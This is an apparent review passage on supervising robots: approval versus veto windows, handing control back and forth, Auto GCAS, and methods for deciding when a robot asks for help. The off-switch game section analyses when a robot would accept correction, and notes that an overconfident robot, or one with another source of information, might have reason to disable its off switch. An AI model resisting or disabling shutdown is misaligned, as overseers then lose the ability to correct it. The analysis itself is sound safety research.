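| Pictures judged correctly | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Time per picture | 3.5 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Time to deal with an intruder | 7.5 seconds | 6.9 seconds |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0–100) | 38 | 39 |
| Self-rated situation awareness (1–5) | 4.15 | 4.19 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and neither was the effect of participants' training. Reynolds attributes this partly to the small sample. But the variation he reports gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy of roughly two percentage points either side of zero, so a large effect on accuracy is unlikely in this task.

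The better explanation is that the participants hardly used the veto window. They had fifteen seconds for each picture but took less than four, and no participant let the software process more than one picture by itself. The two arrangements therefore became almost the same task. Reynolds notes that people in the 2004 follow-up also usually answered for themselves. Westin's air traffic controllers did much the same, and he too found no difference between advice that expired if the controller did nothing and advice that went ahead.

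Participants did not need long because most pictures were obvious at a glance and the rest were so unclear that looking longer did not help. Some said that when in doubt they would not risk marking a friendly vehicle as a threat, so they were weighing the consequences of a mistake even in a simulator.

Wasson had used the same missions in 2005, with a smaller cash prize, and also found almost equal accuracy: 89% with approval and 88% with the veto window. But Wasson's participants took about 4.6 seconds per picture with approval and 6.0 with the veto window, perhaps because some of them let the countdown run. Reynolds offered $100 to the best performer, and several participants said the money kept them attentive, an incentive that a night supervisor at a chemical plant doesn't have.

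*Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies* (Liu, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011) is a journal version of the Embry-Riddle study and should not count as a separate replication. In *Effects of System Automation Management Strategies and Multi-mission Operator-to-vehicle Ratio*, Liu, Wasson and Vincenzi (2009) compared approval with veto while varying the number of drones per operator. They expected the best number to depend on whether the system used approval or veto, and suggested that future systems might have to switch between the two as the number changes.

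### What pilots prefer

In a survey by Olson and Sarter, airline pilots generally preferred approval because it left them in control of what the automation did. They leaned more towards a veto window when they imagined high workload, a complex task, little time or low stakes.

A veto window makes sense when a missed error would do little harm. Time pressure is a worse reason to use one. In Olson and Sarter's simulator experiment, pilots missed more conflicts under time pressure even though they had to consent to each action. With a veto window, a hurried pilot would not have to answer, but the automation would carry out any action the pilot had no time to examine. Preferring a veto window under time pressure is still understandable, because an aircraft keeps moving while its automation waits for an answer.

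Reynolds's participants were less keen on the veto window. Most found the automatic processing more of a nuisance than a help, probably because the pictures were easy and the countdown saved them nothing.

People may want approval for some decisions and a veto window for others, but later experiments that Ruff and Calhoun describe suggest that offering both could slow them down. Volunteers assigned new jobs to several simulated drones and then rerouted the drones to do those jobs. They finished faster when both tasks had a similar amount of automation than when one had a lot and the other had little. A follow-up with a heavier workload suggested the same, and Ruff and Calhoun suspect that people lost track of how much the automation was doing at each stage.

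Neither experiment mixed approval with veto, but the same confusion would be more dangerous in a system that did. A supervisor who thinks the robot is waiting for approval may put off looking at its proposal, and the robot may set off in the meantime. The screen should therefore show, next to every proposal, what will happen if the supervisor does nothing.

### When the robot makes the schedule

Approval may help people stay aware of what a robot is doing by involving them in its decisions. *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (Gombolay, Bair and colleagues, 2017) describes a related experiment that gives some idea of how much involvement that takes. In it, 20 university students built Lego models in a team with a real wheeled two-armed robot and a human assistant. The robot could only fetch kits of parts, while the people could also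 assemble them.

In one version, the student decided who did each task. In another, the student chose their own tasks and the robot divided up the rest. In the third, the robot assigned everything. The students then had three minutes to study the finished schedule before work began. After about 200 seconds of work, the experimenters stopped the team without warning and asked what everyone was doing, had done and would do next.

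The researchers counted mistakes in each answer:

mistakes = tasks wrongly listed + tasks wrongly left out

If a student said the robot was fetching kit E when it was fetching kit F, that counted as two mistakes, one for listing E and one for leaving out F.

| Who assigned the tasks | Mistakes about current tasks | Mistakes about all past tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 1.00 | 3.38 |
| Student and robot | 0.67 | 6.67 |
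| Robot | 2.13 | 7.88 |

Students whose robot assigned every task made significantly more mistakes about current tasks than students who shared the decisions with the robot, and significantly more about past tasks than students who assigned everything themselves. The other differences in the table could be due to chance, because each group had only about seven people. Students who made the whole schedule were the most confident that they knew what their teammates were doing.

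The students didn't approve or veto anything, so the experiment doesn't show whether approval or veto is better. It does suggest that reading a finished plan for three minutes is a poor substitute for helping to make it. A supervisor who approves a ready-made plan is closer to the students who received the robot's schedule than to those who wrote their own. Students who assigned all the tasks also spent extra time thinking about them before the review, which may explain part of their advantage.

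Gombolay and colleagues advise leaving the main decisions with the person if that person will probably have to step in, or if poor awareness would have serious consequences. Otherwise the robot can make them, which earlier work found to be faster and which people tend to prefer. As a compromise, the inspection robot's supervisor could choose which gauges matter most and the robot could plan the rest of the round.

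### Why the results differ

The default on silence can affect the outcome directly only when the supervisor doesn't answer. Suppose a supervisor judges proposals equally well under both arrangements but leaves a share u of them unanswered. With e again as the share of proposals that are wrong and L as the loss from a wrong one that goes ahead, let G be the loss from leaving a sound one waiting. The average extra loss from using a veto window instead of approval is then

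u × (e × L − (1 − e) × G)

With e = 0.02, L = 1,000 and G = 10, the part in brackets is 10.2. If the supervisor misses half the proposals, the veto window does worse by 5.1 per proposal. If they miss one in twenty, the difference is about 0.5, which would be hard to detect in a small experiment. The veto window does better when G is above about 20.4, the same break-even point as before.

In Reynolds's experiment, u was tiny. If every participant had let one of their 15 pictures go unchecked, that would have been 24 of the 360 pictures. About five of those would have had a wrong label, lowering accuracy by just over one percentage point. Window length is therefore a good explanation for his result. With a three-second countdown, many participants would have run out of time, and approval and veto would have become different tasks.

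Supervisors may also pay less attention when they know the robot will continue without them. Reynolds's participants showed no sign of this, since they spent about as long on each picture whether or not the robot waited for them. They may have kept checking because the software was so often wrong. If it mislabelled one picture in five and participants still got about 95% right, they must have corrected more than three-quarters of its mistakes. Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command in a long run of ordinary ones, stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

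Error rate could therefore explain why Ruff and her co-authors found a difference and Reynolds did not. People have more reason to relax when an aid is right 95% of the time than when it is right 80% of the time, so having to respond to its proposals may do more to keep them involved. But the studies also differed in their tasks and displays, so testing this explanation would require an experiment that changes only the error rate.

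The number of vehicles explains less of the difference in results. Ruff and her co-authors favoured approval with up to four drones, while the MIT researchers reported better scores for veto with four. The work each drone requires of the operator probably matters more. For example, four drones that each need one decision an hour are less work than one that needs a decision every ten seconds.

The MIT experiment gives the most direct evidence about tempo, because each person ran both a quiet and a busy mission. The kind of help made no significant difference to scores in the quiet mission, but the recommendation group did worse in the busy one. This fits the expectation that extra decisions do most harm when people are short of time. But the recommendation group did worse largely because its members kept rescheduling strikes, so the result doesn't show that answering a robot's requests would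 have slowed them as much.

These comparisons support requiring approval when unanswered proposals are common and a wrong action is much worse than a delay. A veto window makes more sense when waiting is harmful and the action is easy to reverse. When the supervisor answers nearly everything in time, the choice between approval and veto matters much less than whether the display shows what is wrong.

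### Students, simulators and scripted mistakes

The main experiments had 12, 12 and 24 participants, and the MIT groups had three people each, so one unusually good or bad operator can change a group's average considerably. Most of the participants at MIT and Embry-Riddle were young, and Reynolds's participants had only five minutes of practice. Experienced supervisors might know better which proposals deserve attention, or might have got used to approving them.

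Half an hour in a simulator is also too short to show what happens over months. Reynolds's participants were already complaining of boredom, even with a prize to win. On a real night shift, the share of unanswered proposals could be far higher, and what the robot does when nobody answers would then matter more.

The automation in these drone studies was much simpler than a robot run by a learned model. Ruff's aid and Reynolds's recogniser made mistakes at rates the experimenters set, and the MIT drones fired according to fixed rules. A learned policy's mistakes may instead come in clusters, for example after the lighting changes, which a steady error rate of 5% or 20% doesn't reproduce.

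A recent experiment is closer to current robots but does not compare approval with veto. Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, showed 33 people video simulations of a ground robot carrying supplies while a drone scouted ahead. One version of the robot asked the operator whether to take over, and the other carried on without input. People felt more responsible with the version that asked, and did not report a significantly higher workload. When the drone's pictures conflicted with the robot's sensors, people were more likely to take control but did not take significantly longer to decide. The version that did not ask gave people no chance to object, so the experiment does not show whether a veto window would have made them feel equally responsible.

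## Taking control from a robot that is already acting

Approval and a veto window both come before the robot moves. A supervisor who notices a problem once it is moving has to override the robot by stopping it, changing what it is doing or taking over the controls.

### Stop, correct, take over, hand back

Stopping the robot demands the least of the supervisor, who only needs to know that something is wrong. Correcting it, for instance by shifting its path a metre to the left while its software keeps driving, also requires the supervisor to know what the robot should do instead. In a full takeover, the supervisor directs every movement, usually with a joystick. A takeover normally ends with a hand-back, when the robot's software resumes control.

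The robot keeps moving while all this happens. Suppose the inspection robot is crossing the storeroom at one metre a second when its camera first shows the oil. If the link delay is a second and a half each way and the supervisor takes two seconds to react, the robot walks five metres before the command arrives and may already be standing in the oil.

Stopping a robot in mid-motion can also cause an accident. A wheeled robot can brake, but a legged one may have a foot in the air, and an arm may be holding something heavy. When a person takes over, the joystick's position may not match the robot's current movement, so the robot can lurch.

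The supervisor also has to work out where the robot is, which way it is facing and what is behind it. Someone who has been watching another screen may know none of this. The camera shows the oil ahead but not the shelves behind, and a supervisor who backs out in a hurry can hit them.

### What the person changed

When a person hands control back, the robot lacks information about what that person did. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues described this problem in their 1997 paper *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*, while developing robot software at NASA's Johnson Space Center. In traded control, as they define it, a robot does most of its work alone, but a person sometimes takes complete control for a difficult step or to get the robot out of danger. If that person forgets to secure a fastener, the robot may carry on as though it were tight. Smaller differences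 from what the robot expects, such as a tool left at a slightly different angle, are probably more common.

Their remedy was to keep the robot's monitoring running while the person worked. The software confirms each step with the sensors it would use for its own work, or with a camera if those sensors can't confirm it. In one simulated example, the person is supposed to pick up a light with the robot's left arm but mistakenly picks up a fire extinguisher with the right. The software keeps waiting until the left arm has the light. It also checks the right arm, so the robot has a record of the extinguisher before it resumes work.

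Checking everything after each hand-back would take too long, so the software checks only what the person's actions are likely to have changed, and it can miss unexpected side effects. Kortenkamp and his co-authors also wanted people to be able to tell the robot about changes that its sensors can't detect. The inspection robot needs this too, because if the supervisor steers it out of the oil and presses "resume" without marking the oil on its map, the robot may plan the same detour again. The 1997 paper describes early prototypes and doesn't measure how many errors the checks prevent.

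People can correct some learned policies with a nudge, as in *RoboPrompt*, or by speaking, as in *SRT-H*. The robot's behavior after the person hands back control is harder to predict, because the policy learned from examples and the person may leave the arm in a position that few of those examples covered. The robot may then move strangely or repeat the movement the person just corrected, so it is risky for the supervisor to look away in the first few seconds.

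### Software that takes the controls

Control can also pass from the person to the robot. An operator driving a rescue robot by joystick may turn away to answer a radio and leave the robot standing still. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) presents a controller that detects this lack of progress and lets the robot drive itself. If the robot then drives badly, the controller gives control back to the person.

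A route planner runs in the background with a map that leaves out unexpected obstacles and sensor noise. It continually calculates how fast an ideal robot would be moving towards the destination, and the controller compares this with the robot's actual speed:

gap = ideal speed − actual speed

A brief gap may mean nothing, so the controller keeps a running average:

new average = 0.06 × latest gap + 0.94 × previous average

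The first version switched control whenever the average gap exceeded 0.07 metres a second. The robot's limited acceleration capped the gap at 0.1. If the average started at zero and the operator left the robot standing with the gap at that maximum, the controller would switch at the twentieth reading. Chiou and his co-authors chose the threshold and the weights by replaying recordings of earlier operators and looking for the settings that best matched when those operators had switched.

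In a pilot test, this version switched far too often. The final version sorts the average into overlapping categories of small, medium and large. It switches only if the gap is large and the robot is not reversing, since a reversing robot is probably getting out of a tight spot. An alarm, a synthetic voice and an on-screen message announce each switch.

### A simulated maze and a real corridor

In the simulated test, 16 people drove a robot through a maze-like arena and back. At some points, artificial noise disrupted the robot's sensors, and at others the operator had to compare pictures of rotated objects. In the physical test, 12 people drove a real robot around offices and a corridor at the University of Birmingham. They looked for hazard signs and stuffed animals. A meerkat represented a living victim and a teddy bear represented a dead one. A box that was not on the robot's map narrowed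 the entrance to one office.

| Who could switch control | Simulation: time | Simulation: workload | Real robot: time | Real robot: workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (joystick only) | – | – | 366.3 s | 38.9 |
| Person only | 418.5 s | 43.6 | 327.9 s | 25.9 |
| Person and software | 374.2 s | 33.2 | 349.5 s | 29.9 |
| Software only | 392.3 s | 28.9 | – | – |

In the simulation, people finished about 44 seconds sooner and reported less workload when the software could also switch, and both differences were statistically significant. But the person-only results came from the same people seven months earlier, so everyone had already practised by the time they tried the new controller. The software also started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run, and none for four of the 16 people, so its switches probably don't account for the whole 44 seconds. Knowing that it would step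 in may have helped people concentrate on the pictures. One participant said that a neglected robot would "at least" do "something meaningful".

The physical test is the fairer comparison because each person tried all three arrangements and the order varied. People were about 22 seconds slower when the software could also switch than when only they could. That difference was not significant, and with 12 people the test could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Person-only switching was significantly faster than the joystick alone, but mixed control was not.

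Neither test covered the situations where Chiou and his co-authors expect software switching to matter most, such as a lost connection or an operator who is suddenly unable to act. Software switching could still prevent the loss of a robot in such an emergency, even if it doesn't help on an ordinary run.

### Conflict for control

Many of the operators in the Birmingham building found the software intrusive at times. An operator might drive up to a hazard sign to read it while the controller's destination was still the centre of the office. The controller would detect poor progress and make the robot drive itself. The operator would then press the button to take control back, but the controller could take over again a few seconds later, an example of conflict for control. In shared control, the conflict takes the form of the operator and controller giving conflicting commands at the same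 time.

Control switched between operator and software an average of 15.1 times per run when either could start a switch, and 9.1 times when only the operator could. In the mixed runs, the software started 3.4 of the switches and operators started 11.7, which is 2.6 more than they made in the operator-only runs. Operators may well have made the extra switches to undo the software's. Runs with more software switches also took longer, possibly because the conflict slowed operators down or because the software stepped in more often for operators who were already struggling.

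The controller could not switch again for a couple of seconds after each switch, but operators often needed longer to finish what they were doing. A longer wait would reduce conflict over control but leave a neglected robot standing still for longer. A robot's speed does not show whether its operator is distracted or reading a sign.

### Attention and intention

A mixed-initiative controller can check whether the operator is paying attention before it hands over control. *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control* (Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues, 2021) uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which way the operator's head is turned. If the operator is facing away from the screen, the robot drives itself. With the older controller, if sensor noise disrupted the robot while the operator was busy with another task, the robot could hand control to the operator even though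 they weren't looking at the screen.

Eight people tried both controllers in a simulation. With the webcam, they gave more correct answers on the second task (8.5 against 7.6) and reported less workload (30.4 against 34.9), but neither difference was statistically significant, and driving times were almost identical. Head direction is a rough guide to attention, since an operator can face the screen while thinking about something else. If the robot keeps driving because nobody is watching, its sensors may be unreliable, and stopping could be safer.

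*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) combined the webcam with an estimate of where the operator is trying to go. The software assigns a probability to each possible destination from its distance and the direction the robot is facing. The controller applies its rules in order of importance. If the operator is looking away, it generally makes sure the robot is driving itself. If the operator is watching and appears to be exploring something of interest, it leaves them in control. It compares actual progress with ideal progress only if neither rule applies.

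Thirteen people used the old and new controllers in a simulated disaster site:

| Average per run | Older controller | Hierarchical controller |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Conflicts counted by experimenters | 9.92 | 4.77 |
| Conflicts reported by operators | 9.00 | 3.85 |
| All switches of control | 28.2 | 16.4 |
| Time | 283 s | 272 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 43.7 | 40.0 |

Ten of the 13 had no collisions with the new controller, compared with five with the old one. The differences in conflicts and switches were statistically significant, but those in time and workload were not. The paper also reports a significant difference in collisions, but the p-value it prints, 0.23, would not be significant. This is probably a misprint for 0.023, which matches the test statistic.

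Operators blamed most of their collisions on the conflict, which is plausible because they were trying to steer through narrow spaces while control kept changing. But both controllers in the experiment could take over, so it doesn't show that the new one is better than letting only the person switch, which did at least as well in the Birmingham building. The software also needs prior knowledge of the area to recognise exploration, so it may misread an operator who stops to look at something unexpected.

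A different approach is to require agreement. Panagopoulos and his co-authors describe one system that transfers control only if the other side consents, and another in which the person and the software negotiate. Requiring consent should prevent the repeated switching, but a robot that has to wait for consent can't help an operator who has fainted.

### Practice, trust and personality

Practice makes all of these comparisons harder to interpret. In the training study by Chiou and colleagues, 20 people each drove the same simulated route five times. Their average time fell from about 291 seconds to 281 with both person-only switching and mixed control. An experienced operator took 272 or 273 seconds, so the volunteers still had room to improve after about 75 minutes. Every collision happened while a person was driving.

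*Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same 20 people's answers to questions about trust after each run. Under mixed control, average trust in the robot rose from 4.6 to 4.9 on a five-point scale, and ratings of how well robot and operator understood each other rose from 4.15 to 4.8. Both ratings also rose under person-only switching, but not significantly. With ten people in each group, this is weak evidence that mixed control builds trust faster. Under mixed control, people who gave higher ratings for understanding switched less often and finished sooner.

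The volunteers also completed a questionnaire about locus of control, which is how far people believe that their own actions, rather than luck or other people, determine what happens to them. Those who believed more strongly in their own control trusted the robot less under person-only switching, but there was no such link under mixed control. People who feel solely responsible may be reluctant to let the robot drive, and so may never see how well it does. But the researchers tested many correlations on small groups, and no volunteer believed strongly in luck or outside forces.

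Personal style also affects how often people switch. In the earlier maze experiment, people who switched often when only they could switch also did so under mixed control (a correlation of 0.85), but they did not perform better. Chiou and his co-authors tuned their controller to match when operators had switched, so it may reflect some of the operators' habits as well as their good judgement.

### Who should have the last word?

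Some people argue that a person must always be able to stop the robot, as the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems. One reason is that the person may know something the sensors can't detect. *Mixed-Initiative Control of a Roadable Air Vehicle for Non-Pilots* (Dorneich, Letsu-Dake and colleagues, 2015) describes controls for a flying car whose sensors could find obstacles at a landing site but could not tell flat rock from mud, so the design left the final decision to land to the person on board.

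The other side points out that a person may be unable to act, or may act wrongly when there is no time to recover. Fighter pilots can fly a working aircraft into the ground because they faint during a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate too hard on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

Warnings can't reliably prevent a crash into the ground, because an unconscious pilot can't respond and a disoriented one may respond wrongly. The US Air Force therefore uses the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot.

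The U.S. Air Force says the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in 103 test flights, which ended in 2010. It entered service on the F-16 in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* credits it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. An undated page from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Counting saves involves judging what would have happened without the system. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports three activations on the F-22, another fighter, between 2016 and 2021. The Air Force's safety centre counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin considers only one definite.

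### A recovery the pilot can cancel but not steer

Auto GCAS largely avoids conflict for control by waiting until the last moment to act. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the system's design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. Avoiding the collision comes last because pilots might switch off a system that endangered or annoyed them, and it would then do little good. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that, under the first principle, a system that can't verify which way up the aircraft is should disable itself rather than risk steering into the ground.

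To find out how late the system should act, test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they felt they had to, and rated their anxiety. The designers used the results to set a "nuisance budget", which is how long before the last possible moment a recovery can start without seeming premature to pilots. Lyons and his co-authors interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms contributed most to their trust in the system.

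Pilots accepted Auto GCAS while the Birmingham operators fought their controller, largely because a pilot two seconds from hitting a mountain rarely has a good reason to continue, whereas an operator whose robot is moving slowly may have several. This also suggests that automation could resolve the air traffic controllers' dilemma over whether to intervene early or late, since a computer can wait longer than a person and still complete the manoeuvre in time.

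Pilots still wanted final authority, and the test team at first let them override any recovery. But if a pilot moved the controls the wrong way for 0.3 seconds, the aircraft could lose hundreds of extra feet of altitude, according to the engineer Mark Skoog, quoted by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. The team therefore stopped pilots from rolling or turning the aircraft during a recovery. Pilots could still pull up harder, within limits, and could deliberately cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

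Don Bateman of Honeywell went further in Aviation Today (2003), defending a similar system called Auto-Avoid by comparing it to the automatic stabilisers that aircraft had used for years, which he thought no pilot would want to turn off. The comparison is weaker if the map is wrong or a sensor fails, because the pilot may then be the only one who can notice the error. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) still lists among its basic requirements that the pilot be able to intervene.

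Automatic protection can also encourage people to take more risks. Lyons and his co-authors warn that pilots who expect the system to save them may fly more aggressively. Similarly, the plant's supervisor could drive the inspection robot faster by joystick because it brakes for obstacles by itself.

Protections that limit a person's control make most sense for dangers that the robot can measure reliably. Auto GCAS protects against hitting mountains, which stay where the map shows them, and pulling up is nearly always safe. Its success is a poor argument for locking people out of robots in general, because pallets move, spilled oil is on no map, and a robot that stops may block an exit. Much as some driverless cars may reject advice from remote staff, the inspection robot could reasonably block joystick commands that would drive it off the edge of a loading dock. But the supervisor would still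 need a deliberate way to switch that protection off, for example if a faulty sensor reported an edge in the middle of a corridor and the robot would not move.

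## When the robot should ask

Most of a robot's decisions never reach its supervisor. The robot's software has to choose which ones to ask about, because asking about all of them would wear the supervisor out, and if the robot never asked, nobody would check its decisions until something visibly went wrong. The software usually chooses by estimating how likely the robot is to be wrong.

### Act, ask or do nothing

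The standard way to make that choice comes from office software. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, LookOut filled in an appointment, asked the user first or did nothing.

Horvitz gave a value between 0 and 1 to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. The program then makes the choice with the highest average value. The values in this table are invented:

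| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, acting is worth p, asking is worth 0.7 + 0.2p and doing nothing is worth 1 − p. Doing nothing is best when p is below 25%, acting is best above 87.5%, and asking is best in between. These thresholds vary with the circumstances. If the user is absorbed in other work and an unwanted question is worth only 0.5 instead of 0.7, asking is best only between about 36% and 83%.

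A robot with a plan ready often has only two choices, acting and asking. Let p now be the probability that the plan is wrong, L the loss from an error, and q the cost of a question, including the supervisor's time and the robot's wait. Horvitz's comparison leaves out wrong answers, so let h be the probability that the person answers wrongly. The average losses are

acting: p × L

asking: q + h × L

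so asking pays when

p > h + q / L

If a wrong action does harm L = 100, a question burdens the supervisor by q = 2, and the supervisor is wrong with probability h = 0.05, the robot should ask when its own chance of error is above 7%. It should therefore ask at 10% and act at 5%. If the supervisor is busy and q rises to 10, the threshold rises to 15%. Greater harm lowers the threshold, but never below 5%, because at that point the supervisor is as likely to be wrong as the robot.

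The rule assumes that the person works out the answer independently. If they only approve or reject the robot's plan, the earlier test of whether approval is worthwhile applies instead. With the same L and q, and a supervisor who never stops a sound plan, the threshold for asking is about 2% if the supervisor catches 90% of errors and 13% if they catch 15%. A careless supervisor should therefore get fewer questions, although this makes the robot less safe.

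LookOut also had two features that would suit a robot. It waited before offering help, and waited longer after a long message, to give users time to read. When it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing. Similarly, the inspection robot could walk to the storeroom door, which it can do safely, and ask its question there with a better picture.

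### The off-switch game

Asking is useful only if the robot accepts the answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot that calculates the value of its choices would have reason to accept it. In the game, the robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure how the person values a particular action. It can act immediately without asking, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the action and letting the person allow it or switch the robot off.

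Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to a perfect judge, who allows the action only when it is good, is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A judge who errs a fifth of the time stops some good actions and allows some bad ones, so deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. The second column shows the same calculations for an action that is good with probability 0.95.

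| Robot's choice | Good with probability 0.6 | Good with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Act | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer to a judge who errs a fifth of the time | 3.2 | 7.4 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the action could be either good or bad, because the judge's answer tells the robot which it is. With the fallible judge, deferring is best only when the probability that the action is good is between about 33% and 89%. Above about 89%, the robot does better to act without asking.

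For a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a normal curve, with mean μ and variance σ², they give a general formula:

advantage of deferring = σ² × s − |μ| × c

s measures how strongly the person's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's true value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. A robot gains more from deferring when it is uncertain and the person can tell good actions from bad, and less when it expects the action to be very good or very bad and the person often overrules it.

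One objection is that the robot's willingness to accept correction depends on its opinion of the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, and argue that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. But the same reasoning could lead a robot to ignore a competent adult. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too certain of what a person wants, and knows the person to be irrational, has less incentive to let them switch it off.

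People may make fewer mistakes when the stakes are high, which is how Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error. If the judge wrongly stopped the good action 8% of the time and allowed the bad one only 1% of the time, deferring would be worth 8.7 even in the second column, slightly more than acting. But designers can't count on such a judge, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a message from the person to the robot and finds that the person has no incentive to lie, though they can still be mistaken.

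The robot's overconfidence is a harder problem, because the robot uses its own estimate to decide whether to ask. Suppose it puts the chance that the action is good at 95% when the true figure is 60%. It acts, expecting to gain 8.5, but loses 2 on average. Deferring even to the fallible judge would have gained 3.2 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct. Adding doubt is a poor remedy, because a robot that is unsure about everything can't pick out the actions worth proposing, and the resulting loss grows with the number of actions available.

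The game also covers only a single decision, in which the person's answer is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn more from another source, it might have reason to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide. On a real inspection robot, engineers can wire the stop button to work whatever the software calculates. But the decision to ask still depends on the software's estimate of its own error, so that estimate has to be accurate.

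### KnowNo and the options that remain

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses overconfidence in robots that plan with a language model. The model can score each possible plan, but the scores aren't reliable probabilities, so a rule such as "ask below 80%" has no known error rate. The paper's system, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the scores into a set of options that contains the right one at a rate the user chooses in advance.

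Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then scores all five.

To set the cut-off, people mark the right option in 400 example scenarios, and the software records the score the model gave it. The software then sorts these scores from highest to lowest. If the options the robot keeps should include the right one at least 85% of the time, the cut-off is score number 341, which is 85% of 401, rounded up. If that score is 0.2, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.2 in a new scenario. When the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.3, the robot keeps both and asks which to use. When they score 0.9 and 0.05, it keeps only the plastic bowl and acts.

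Ren and colleagues make the cut-off slightly stricter in practice, in case the examples happen to be unrepresentative. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on the lowest score the right option receives at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. Labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

They tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen:

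| Task | Target | How often the robot asked | Success with help | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | 75% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials | 74% | 38% |
| Office kitchen | 85% | 67% of tasks | 76% | 51% |

KnowNo asked for help in two out of three kitchen tasks, while a simpler method that added up the raw scores asked in 81% for the same share of correct plans. Two out of three is still a lot, but many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot with clearer orders should need less help. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, a language model biased towards certain answer letters, the system still met its target but had to ask in 86% of tasks.

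The guarantee covers the choice of plan, not the robot's movements. In the kitchen, 87% of the plans were right but only 76% of the tasks succeeded. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the language model has an accurate description of the scene. If the description leaves out the oil on the storeroom floor, "cross the storeroom" may be the only option left, in which case the inspection robot will set off without asking.

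The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the tasks in which the robot doesn't ask for help. In the kitchen, the robot didn't ask in 33% of tasks, and 13% of all plans were wrong. The published figures don't show how many of those errors occurred when it didn't ask. If all of them did, the robot was wrong in about two-fifths of the tasks it did without asking. The real share may be far lower, but an 85% target for all tasks doesn't rule out one that high.

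### A budget for questions

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), which predates KnowNo, has the robot ask for help with movements rather than plans. The robot is trained on examples of a person doing a job by remote control, and the software hands control to the person when the situation is novel or risky.

The software measures novelty by training several versions of the robot's policy on different samples of the examples and checking how much their proposed movements differ. A separate network measures risk by estimating the robot's chance of finishing the job from its current position. A situation can be risky without being novel. For example, a ring jammed against the side of a peg may be familiar to a robot that is threading rings, but the robot is still likely to fail from there.

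The supervisor chooses how often the robot should ask, such as at 1% of time steps, and the software sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that 1% of past situations exceed each one. In the main simulated task, threading a ring over a peg, novelty triggered a request at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. The robot takes control back only when the movement it would choose is close to the person's and the risk has fallen below the median, which makes it less likely to ask again straight away.

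Hoque and colleagues then gave each trained robot 20 attempts with a person available to help:

| How the robot got help | Successes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger, both tests | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without the novelty test | 12 |
| ThriftyDAgger without the risk test | 18 |
| SafeDAgger | 17 |
| LazyDAgger | 11 |
| The person watched and decided when to step in | 20 |

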